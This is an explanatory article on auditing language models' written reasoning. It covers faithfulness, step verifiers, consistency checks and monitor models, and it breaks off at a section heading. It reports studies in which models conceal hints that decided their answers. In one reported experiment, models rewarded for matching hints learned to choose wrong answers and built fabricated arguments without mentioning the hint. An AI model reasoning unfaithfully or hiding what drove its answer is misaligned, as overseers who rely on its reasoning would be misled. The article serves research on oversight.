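# Auditing a language model's reasoning path with explainability methods

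## What a reasoning path is and when it counts as sound

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. When a question takes several steps, most current models write some of those steps out before giving an answer. This written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. The steps can contain errors that don't show in the final answer, and the numerical operations inside the model can reach the answer by a different route. Auditing a reasoning path means checking for both problems using explainability methods, which many researchers call interpretability methods. Some of these methods only read or edit the text, while others measure or alter the numbers inside the model.

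A reasoning path is the sequence of intermediate results that leads to an answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, write it as a chain of states,

$$s_1 = f_1(x),\quad s_2 = f_2(s_1),\quad \ldots,\quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}),$$

where *x* is the question and each *f* is an operation whose choice can depend on the results so far. Take the question "what is 15% of 80, plus 8?" The first state is 12 and the second is 20, which is the answer. Nothing in the notation requires anyone to write the 12 down. It could sit in the text, or only in the machinery.

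### How a model gets from one word to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Everything the model has written is therefore part of its next input. Once it has written "12", that token is available to it in the same way as the user's question.

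Each run of the model, called a forward pass, starts by turning every token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. In the previous year's draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, a layer does two things. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token's vector separately. Attention is what lets a model connect "it" with "chicken" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", and with "road" if the last word is "wide". In outline, the attention output for token *i* is a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

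$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here *v*, *q* and *k* are vectors that the model computes from the tokens, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in *q* and *k*. The better *q<sub>i</sub>* matches *k<sub>j</sub>*, the more of *v<sub>j</sub>* goes into the sum. The softmax function turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

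A layer doesn't overwrite what it receives. It adds to it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the rule as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the vector for one token after layer *ℓ* and *F<sub>ℓ</sub>* is whatever that layer computes. That vector is an activation: the model's internal state at one layer and one word. Because layers add, an intermediate result that appears in layer 10 can still be there in layer 30, and this is one reason researchers have any hope of finding a "12" in the middle of the stack. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

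### Why there are two candidate paths

Within a forward pass, information only moves upward through the layers. If a late layer produces a useful result, the early layers can't work on it unless it becomes a token and comes back in as input. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe written reasoning as working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes the same point by counting passes. A model that writes *T* tokens runs *T* passes in sequence instead of one, linked by those tokens. If filler text replaces the steps on a task that needs them, accuracy falls to what the model achieves without written reasoning.

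So on hard enough problems, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text. But it can also do a lot of computation in a single pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that can occur between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bound ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest version to 11,662 in the largest. A trained model may use only a small part of that depth, but calculating a percentage and an addition doesn't need much of it.

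The model could therefore reach 20 in two ways. It might write "12", take it back in as input and add 8, or its internal computation might produce 20 before the first word of explanation appears. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write its steps from those on which it merely tends to, and the 15% question is surely easy enough to be the second kind. Even on hard tasks, their argument guarantees only that some of the relevant reasoning appears in the text.

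An auditor often can't see both paths. Developers may show the full written reasoning, a summary of it, or nothing, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports. With only a summary, an auditor can check the claims it contains but not the steps it omits. Activations are even harder to get, because the developers of many leading models don't share them with outsiders.

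### Correctness, use and completeness

An audit has three questions to answer. Are the written steps correct? Did the model use them? Was anything decisive left out?

Correctness depends on whether each step is sound, meaning that its factual premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) shows how the same false sentence can violate either requirement, depending on context. "Albert Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and it is an invalid inference if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

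In the best case, a model's steps are sound and the model uses them to reach its answer. Suppose a model answers the 15% question with the steps "15% of 80 is 12; 12 plus 8 is 20." Both steps are sound, and if the model used them, changing the 12 to 14 and letting it continue would change the answer to 22.

A different model writes "15% of 80 is 10; 10 plus 8 is 20." Both steps are wrong, since 15% of 80 is 12 and 10 plus 8 is 18, but the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Anyone who marks only final answers would give this full credit. The model probably didn't get 20 from these steps, because it would be quite a coincidence for the second error to cancel the first exactly, but we can't confirm this from the text alone.

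In a third run, the model writes the same words as in the good case, "15% of 80 is 12; 12 plus 8 is 20", but it had already computed 20 internally before the explanation began. If the 12 is changed to 14, the answer stays at 20. The steps are still sound, but the answer did not depend on them. A reader cannot tell this run from the good one, because the text is identical.

The steps a model really used can also be wrong. If it writes "15% of 80 is 10; 10 plus 8 is 18" and answers 18, the text may accurately describe how it made the mistake. Nwadike and colleagues stress that evidence that a trace reflects what the model relied on does not show that the trace is right.

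A reasoning path can also have the other two properties without being complete. Suppose the model would have misread the question as 15% of the sum of 80 and 8, which is 13.2, if an earlier message in the conversation hadn't shown a similar problem solved by taking the percentage first. The model writes the two sound steps, uses them both, and answers 20, but if the earlier message is deleted, it answers 13.2. The written reasoning is incomplete because it doesn't mention that message, which determined the answer.

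If the written steps had no effect on the answer, something outside them decided it, and one would expect the account to be incomplete. But the internal computation might have gone through 12 and then 20, in the same order as the text. The text would then be a true report of the computation, even though it played no part in it. Editing the words can't reveal this; someone would have to look inside the model. Nwadike and colleagues cite a related complaint by Zaman and Srivastava that many tests conflate whether the text had a causal role with whether it mentions every cause.

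Models do not rarely reach correct answers through invalid steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, in which as many as 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems rested on invalid reasoning. The models it covered are now old, but the figure still shows that a correct answer to a hard problem can be weak evidence of sound reasoning.

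### Kinds of hallucinated step

A hallucinated step states a false or invented fact, result or inference as if it were established. Some authors use "hallucination" only for claims that the source material doesn't support, while others include bad logic. For an audit, it makes sense to sort hallucinated steps by what is needed to detect them.

Detecting invented facts requires an outside source. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses a working definition that suits reasoning well: a statement that contradicts verifiable information about the world and that was central to how the model reached or justified its answer. *HAD* (2025), which presents a set of hallucination-detecting models, separates contradicting a known fact from fabricating something, such as a person or concept. Fabrications are harder to refute, because a reference work can give the correct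 date for an event but won't state that a made-up chemist never existed. Yu and colleagues recommend a verdict of "unknown" for open-ended factual claims when a search finds no source, since that doesn't prove the claim false.

A person or program can detect an invalid inference by redoing the step, without consulting an outside source. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1. It gets three more remainders wrong and then multiplies the wrong values together. The final answer agrees with the faulty working, so checking whether the two are consistent would not reveal the error. In another of their examples, a model makes a false inference near the end that no later step uses. It separately chooses a wrong answer that contradicts its own valid earlier results, so correcting the false inference would not fix the answer.

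Misreported tool or document results are false statements about what the model received. A model may cite a result that the search never returned, or change a number while copying it from a file. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on groups of AI agents in industrial work, has a category for steps that refer to an entity, observation or earlier result that appears nowhere in the preceding record. Yu and colleagues mention models that add nonexistent connections to a graph-coloring puzzle and then reason correctly about the wrong graph. In *MIRAGE* (2026), models that had received no image described one anyway, including features that would justify their chosen answer, which was sometimes correct. These descriptions did not differ noticeably from those that models produce when given a real image, so an auditor needs a record of what the model actually received.

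The categories are usable, though people don't apply them identically. Two members of Yu's group independently labeled 48 traces containing 334 steps. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.653 for unsupported premises and 0.730 for invalid inferences. They agreed on where the first error was in 41 of the 48 traces.

Steps that are correct but unused are a separate fault from hallucinations, since nothing in them is false. They mislead the checker, who confirms that the step is true and then credits the answer with support it never had. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a redundant step as one whose removal doesn't affect the reasoning, but "the reasoning" can mean either the written text or the model's internal computation. "80 is an even number" is redundant in the text, and any reader can see it. "15% of 80 is 12", written after the internal computation has produced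 20, looks necessary in the text, but the model doesn't use it.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Written reasoning can be convincing without showing how a model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should stop conflating two terms from earlier work, "plausible" and "faithful". An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. It can be either one without the other. As their worst case, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model produced it.

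Jacovi and Goldberg also explain why usefulness is no evidence of faithfulness. Imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the tool would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet every highlight would be false as an account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in measuring faithfulness: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary." This seems right, and it rules out the most natural way of checking a chain of thought, which is to ask an expert whether it seems plausible. The expert can judge whether the steps are correct, but finding out whether the model used them takes a different test, such as changing a step that ought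 to matter and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Written reasoning sometimes fails this test.

The word "faithful" has two meanings, which often causes confusion. In work on summarization and document search, a faithful text agrees with its source. Lee and Hockenmaier found both meanings in papers on reasoning. For auditing the path to an answer, the relevant meaning is Jacovi and Goldberg's, in which written reasoning is faithful when it correctly reports what the model used.

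Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and with enough searching someone will find an input where it doesn't match the model. They asked researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both the distinction and the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees, and adds the requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

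### How to score a detector of false steps

Many auditing methods produce a detector that scores how suspicious each written step is and flags the steps that score above a threshold. Suppose a set of traces contains 1,000 steps, of which 50 are false. A detector flags 135 steps, and 40 of those are false.

Recall is the share of false steps that the detector catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are false, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct steps that the detector wrongly flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Because correct steps far outnumber false ones, even a 10% false alarm rate makes about 70% of the flags wrong. If half of the 1,000 steps had been false, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. Precision depends heavily on how common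 errors are, so precision measured on a test set full of planted mistakes won't carry over to ordinary use.

All three numbers change with the threshold. Two other measures summarize performance across all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen false step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is precision averaged over the levels of recall. For random guessing, it roughly equals the share of steps that are false.

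AUROC and AUPR can differ sharply. For example, a detector might rank the two false steps in a ten-step trace as second and fourth most suspicious. It then ranks the false step higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one false and one correct step, so the AUROC is 0.81. But precision is only 50% at each false step, with one false step among the first two and two among the first four, so the AUPR is 0.50. When errors are rare, the AUPR is closer to what an auditor will experience. Both metrics require someone to label the steps true or false beforehand, and with those labels they measure only correctness, so a detector could score perfectly on a trace that the model never used.

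## Checking the written steps without looking inside the model

A competent reader, either a person or another model, can check whether written steps are correct using only the text. Auditors can therefore do this for any model that shows its reasoning. Methods that look inside a model are worth the extra trouble only if they help auditors catch errors they would miss by reading the steps, or answer questions they couldn't answer that way.

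### How often correct answers rest on faulty steps

Current models still make false statements in solutions that reach correct answers, although few of the answers depend on them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered, step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists labeled most of the 237 solutions, two language models debated the errors in all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

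In 22 of those 24 solutions, the model still had a valid argument for its answer despite the error. Eight errors were in lines of thought that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect what the question asked for. The other two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One question asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, when in fact the frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many eigenvalues of a physical system lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that the nonzero ones come in identical pairs, but its count was right because the two it treated as a pair, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both below 14.

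The 16% figure is rough, because experts often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. The physicists and the debating models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but when both named a step, they picked the same one only 51.4% of the time.

In mathematics, the share of correct answers found to have flawed reasoning depends on the standard applied. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) had a very low score for their reasoning. Its human graders gave points for covering the steps of a standard solution, so a low score can reflect missing steps as well as false ones. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *The Open Proof Corpus*, asking former olympiad contestants and finalists to judge whether correct final answers were backed by complete proofs. Under this requirement, OpenAI's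 o3 lost almost 30% of its final-answer accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8%, although the two had scored about the same on answers alone. ProcessBench's 51.8% from 2024 isn't comparable with any of these figures because the models, problems and definitions differ.

The best available figure for medicine comes from an older model, GPT-4o. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) re-marked its responses to calculations such as estimating kidney function from a patient's notes. A response passed only if the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer were all correct. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Hidden reasoning errors do not account for all of the drop, because the new marking also replaced a 5% margin of error with a much tighter rounding rule. The study includes a case in which the final value was correct but several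 intermediate statements were invented.

### How well models find errors by reading

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the physics solutions to eight models acting as monitors. Each monitor read a whole solution without being given the correct answer, then reported whether the solution contained an error and, if so, where the first one was.

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | AUROC |
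|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 0.570 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 0.642 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 0.816 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 0.901 |

Detecting flawed solutions depends heavily on the choice of monitor. DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest recall only because it flags nearly everything, while Fable 5 catches almost three quarters of the flawed solutions with few false alarms. Finding the exact step is harder, and on average the monitors named the first false step in 26.1% of flawed solutions.

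The monitors also did worse when the final answer was correct. They flagged only about half of the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer despite a false step. On average, the eight monitors wrongly flagged 34.5% of sound solutions. At those rates, a monitor checking the 154 solutions with correct answers would flag about 12 flawed solutions and 45 sound ones, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong.

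Giving the monitor the correct answer mostly helps it check the final answer. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied an answer and described it as known to be correct, recall rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers but didn't improve on solutions with correct answers and false steps. They then told seven monitors that the wrong answer in each wrong-answer solution was known to be correct. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously located the first error exactly. Monitors passed the solution as error-free in 98 of those cases when told its wrong answer was correct, compared with only two when given the true answer.

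When the monitors were shown a wrong answer labeled as correct, they reported errors in sound solutions. They flagged 58 percentage points more of these solutions, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. An auditor who wants to know whether the steps are correct should therefore hide the reference answer from the monitor. Reference answers can also be wrong. The researchers rejected or corrected 16 of the 99 they reviewed closely.

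Polished writing is another source of grading mistakes. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), 16 of the 20 largest grading disagreements involved proofs with sophisticated presentation and fundamental logical errors. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes model judges of university-level proofs that gave credit for coherent mathematics irrelevant to the problem. Dekoninck and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that GPT-5 judged whole proofs correctly 89.3% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other in 90.4% of cases. But three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs, which is a good reason not to let a model audit itself.

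### Training a verifier to score each step

A developer can also train a step verifier specifically for this work. Researchers usually call it a process reward model, because its scores can reward good steps when they train other models. Training starts with many worked solutions, split into steps and labeled. The verifier reads the question and the solution up to step *t* and outputs a probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that the step is correct. A common training objective is to minimize

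$$L = -\sum_t \left[y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\right],$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a false one. The penalty is greatest when the verifier is confident and wrong.

Human labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them. They cut a solution off after step *t*, let a model finish it *K* times, and use the share of attempts that reach the known answer *a*\*:

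$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

When a step is labeled by how often attempts continuing from it reach the right answer, the label estimates whether a model can succeed from that point, not whether the step is true. If a model writes "15% of 80 is 10" but usually corrects the error later, most attempts will still reach the right answer and the false step will get a high label. To reduce such labeling errors, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a step is correct even when the final answer is right. The judge checks whether later reasoning corrects a flaw that began in that step.

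Applying the verifier is simple. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the first step that scores below 0.5 counts as the error, and a solution with no such step counts as correct. Scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.72 would put the error at step 3. The usual measure on ProcessBench is an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where *a* is accuracy on solutions with an error and *b* is accuracy on fully correct ones. A verifier that never flags anything has *b* = 1 but *a* = 0, so it scores zero. In that paper's comparison, a verifier trained on estimated labels had a very low F1, and the best overall result came from a verifier with additional large-scale step supervision. Labels that say which steps are wrong still seem hard to replace with information about final answers.

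### Linking steps that depend on each other

A step in a long solution may rely on something written pages earlier, with several abandoned ideas in between. *Graph of Verification* (2025) points out that judging a long chain all at once often fails, while splitting it into tiny steps requires a reliable way to find each step's premises. Those premises are hard to find in loosely written text. Graph-based verifiers try to record which steps support or contradict which others.

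*LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) starts a new step wherever the model writes a word such as "So", "Actually" or "Wait". Each step becomes a node in a graph. For every new step, the program collects possible parents: recent steps on the same branch, earlier steps with more than one supported continuation, and the ends of other branches. A natural language inference model, a classifier trained to tell whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares the new step with each possible parent and the text around it. The program then links the step to up to three parents that support it and up to two that contradict it, if the scores are high enough. A second network reads the finished graph.

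That network predicts whether the final answer is correct, so LCoT-GV doesn't identify false steps. A solution whose errors cancel would count as correct in its training data. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its average accuracy was 87.6% for programming and 78.5% for graduate-level science, but only 72.4% for competition mathematics, where language inference models perform poorly. When Jaulmes and Alam removed the content of the steps and kept only structural information, such as the links between them, accuracy fell to about chance except on programming.

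Other graphs do point to individual steps. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a response about a patient with a mild varicocele (an enlarged vein in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. The response used real facts from the case but moved toward reassurance without further imaging, which a physician marked as misdirected. In the graph, the observation that the varicocele was relevant had support, but two later steps were labeled "orphan" because they lacked it. A general-purpose judge can easily miss the lack of support because each sentence sounds reasonable alone.

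### Comparing reasoning and answers across attempts

Another way to find suspicious reasoning is to ask the same question several times. If the model's supporting story changes each time, its answer is probably a guess, even if the answer stays the same. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, asked a model where a multinational company founded by Robert Smith had its headquarters. The model answered New York in three of four attempts, but with different companies and histories.

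Their method, RACE, takes one main response and five further samples. A small model first condenses the reasoning in each to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds four scores, with higher totals indicating a greater risk that the main answer is false:

$$S_{\mathrm{RACE}} = S_{CC} + S_{AA} + S_{CA} + S_{Coh}$$

*S<sub>CC</sub>* measures how much the condensed reasoning differs between attempts. With *N* samples, it is

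$$S_{CC} = \sum_j w_j\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta(C^{(j)}_{\mathrm{main}}, C_i)\right),$$

where *δ* is the probability that step *j* of the main reasoning contradicts the reasoning in sample *i*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is larger for steps that matter more to the answer. *S<sub>AA</sub>* measures disagreement among the answers. *S<sub>CA</sub>* is high when the main reasoning makes the sampled answers hard to predict, and *S<sub>Coh</sub>* is the share of names and other entities in the original reasoning that disappear when the small model condenses it. A large share suggests a lot of speculation.

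On questions that require combining facts from several documents, RACE had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 across seven reasoning models, which was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than a method that compared only answers. Condensing the reasoning first is essential, because comparing the uncondensed reasoning gave an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66. However, the comparison can miss a false step if the small model drops it while condensing.

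RACE scores the final answer, so an auditor would still have to find the false step. Comparing attempts also can't expose an error that the model makes every time, because agreement is evidence of a stable belief, which may be false.

### Tracing a claim through intermediate outputs

When a system produces its answer in separate stages, an auditor can look for the stage that introduced an error. For example, a system might summarize each chapter of a book, combine the summaries into longer sections, and then write a final summary. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) represents such a process as a graph with a link from each piece of text to any text produced from it.

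VeriTrail splits the final output into factual claims and traces each one backward. A language model selects the sentences that bear on the claim from the immediately preceding texts, then decides whether they fully support it. If they do, VeriTrail moves to the texts those sentences came from. If they don't, it widens the search to the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case the model overlooked evidence. It stops when it reaches the source or after a chosen number of consecutive unsupported verdicts. The model selects sentences by number, and the software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the quoted evidence can't be invented.

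In one example from Microsoft's *VeriTrail* article, the final answer mentions legislative efforts to reduce the cost of diabetes supplies in the US. VeriTrail traces this claim back through three layers of intermediate text to a news article quoting someone about a proposed insulin price cap in North Carolina. For another claim, that problems repairing electric vehicle batteries contribute to slow car sales in China, VeriTrail finds no support in the first two layers it checks, so it attributes the error to the final answer. If an intermediate summary had supported the claim but the summary's inputs had not, VeriTrail would have attributed the error to the summary.

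Requiring more unsupported verdicts before VeriTrail stops reduces false alarms but misses more errors. On answers drawn from news articles, stopping after one verdict caught 89.8% of unsupported claims, with a precision of 55.1%. Requiring three raised precision to 84.5% but reduced the share caught to 55.9%. The human labels covered only the final outputs, so these figures don't measure how often VeriTrail identified the stage where an error was introduced.

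### How a false claim spreads through long reasoning

A single chain of thought has no convenient record of which sentence led to which. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how errors spread within a chain in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*. They used questions about RFCs, the documents that define internet standards, which gave them a limited subject with facts they could look up. They collected five answers to each question from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

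The model answered some questions wrongly even though they contained no errors. Other questions contained three planted falsehoods. For 484 of 863 such questions (56%), at least four of the model's five answers failed to correct all three falsehoods. For 92 (11%), all five answers corrected all three.

In the failed chains, the model adopted only 26% of the planted falsehoods and corrected or rejected the rest. But it introduced an average of 5.25 false claims of its own per chain and kept 56% of them. In some chains it identified a planted error, then made up facts that allowed it to agree with the question. One question rested on the false premise that certain network nodes must validate a checksum, which detects accidental corruption, to prevent someone from forging a security code. The model repeatedly wrote that the security code provides its own protection, then proposed ways the checksum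 might matter, and finally accepted the premise.

Reflection was common in these failures. Chains with planted errors contained an average of 7.12 explicit reflections, and chains that went wrong without a planted error contained 9.33, compared with 4.40 in chains with correct answers. The difference remains after adjusting for length, with about 18 reflections per 100 claims in both failing groups and 12 in the correct group. Hedging words such as "perhaps" were also more common.

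Lu and colleagues argue that reflection can reinforce a false claim, because the model returns to the claim, invents new support for it, and becomes more confident. The examples fit this account, but the counts alone don't show that reflection caused the errors, since a model might reflect more because it is already unsure. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred changes in confidence from reading the chains rather than measuring them. An auditor therefore can't treat a phrase like "wait, let me check" as evidence that the model checked anything.

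They also tried correcting errors near their source. In 40 failed chains, they located the first false claim, inserted a correct statement before, at or after it, and had a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the rest. The model accepted 71.8% of the corrections, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucinated outcome. Earlier corrections had more influence than later ones. In some cases the model accepted the correction and then introduced another error. Some failures may reflect the smaller model's weaker knowledge, but fixing the first false step doesn't guarantee that the rest of the path will be sound.

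### Proofs that a computer can check

An auditor can check some arguments with a program instead of relying on a reader's judgment. In a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, every assumption and inference in a proof has a precise form. The program checks that each inference follows from the assumptions and earlier results under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if the model found the proof by luck or after thousands of failed attempts.

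A proof discussed in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) shows what this would replace. A human gave the proof a grade of 1. GPT-5 Mini graded it 16 times with one set of instructions and gave it an average of 2.94, then graded it 16 times with a fuller template and gave it the maximum of 7 every time. Much depended on an inequality,

$$\delta_i^2 \le \delta_{i-1}^2 - 1,$$

which says that a squared quantity falls by at least 1 at each stage. One grading response objected that the proof gave no clear derivation, while another called the step "clear and valid". In Lean, the author would have to supply the derivation, and no change in grading instructions could make the checker accept the inequality without it.

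Most reasoning that people want to audit can't be put in a form that a proof checker can verify. Someone must first translate the question into formal terms, and the checker can't verify that the translation matches the intended question. The checker also can't establish facts about the world. For example, a proof that a violin's resonance falls when its mass increases depends on a physical model, and the proof could pass the checker even if that model were wrong.

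Much everyday reasoning isn't deductive. A doctor looks for the most likely explanation of a patient's symptoms, knowing that others remain possible. For this reason, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) requires each inference to be clinically defensible given the evidence at that point, but not strictly entailed by it. Programs can still check parts of such reasoning. For medical calculations, Wang and colleagues had models retrieve a formula and write the calculation as code for a computer to run. This removes arithmetic errors, but a correct program will still give a wrong result if the model misread the patient's weight.

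### What a correct text leaves open

A step verifier or a proof checker must give the same verdict on two runs with identical text, even if the model used the written steps in only one of them. Better training can't fix this, because the difference between the runs isn't in the text.

Comparing the reasoning with the answer doesn't establish what the model relied on either. RACE measures how well the reasoning predicts the sampled answers, but it uses its small condensing model to make the predictions. A good score means that the text would lead that small model to those answers, which is weak evidence of what the original model relied on. VeriTrail has better evidence because its graph records which texts the system received at each stage, but a model can receive a document that supports a claim and still write the claim from memory.

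Omissions are even harder to detect. A careful reader can notice a missing step in an argument, but the cause of an answer may lie outside the argument, like the earlier message that kept the model from misreading the 15% question. Researchers can find some of these omissions by adding a hint to the question, running the model with and without it, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the answer changes.

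## Whether the written steps are the reasoning the model used

In a hint experiment, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to one of the options. Only the cases where the model switches from another option to the hinted one count, because there the hint probably decided the answer. A person or another model then checks whether the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint:

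$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option where the text mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the hinted option on 200 of them, and mentions the hint in 50 of those. Its mention rate is 25%. This calculation excludes the 800 questions where the model didn't switch, so it doesn't show that the model hides something in 75% of all its reasoning. Researchers usually call this percentage a faithfulness rate, but strictly it measures whether the reasoning is complete, because a model could use every step it wrote and still leave out the hint.

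### How often models mention a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before answering, by giving them hints about the answer. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored option A, or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system, followed by the answer.

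| Model | Mention rate, all hint types | Mention rate, troubling hints |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

Compared with hints in general, Claude mentioned the troubling hints more often and R1 mentioned them about half as often, so a rate measured with one kind of hint doesn't reliably predict the rate for another. Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

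Anthropic expected that training a model to rely more on its written reasoning would make it mention hints more often. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct results. The mention rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then leveled off at 28% and 20%.

In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. In one question about which of four things increases cancer risk, the hint pointed to fish, and the model wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. This is worse for an auditor than a simple omission, because the model also hallucinated steps to support its answer.

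Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in these experiments were not hard enough to force the models to reason in writing. Korbak and colleagues argue that models need written steps for long chains of dependent reasoning. The low rates don't refute this argument because it doesn't apply to questions like these.

The rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek R1 and found a mention rate of 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's 39%. The likely reasons are more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a judge that accepted more kinds of wording as a mention. Comparisons within one study are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models, across several types of cue.

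### Inconsistent reasoning without a planted hint

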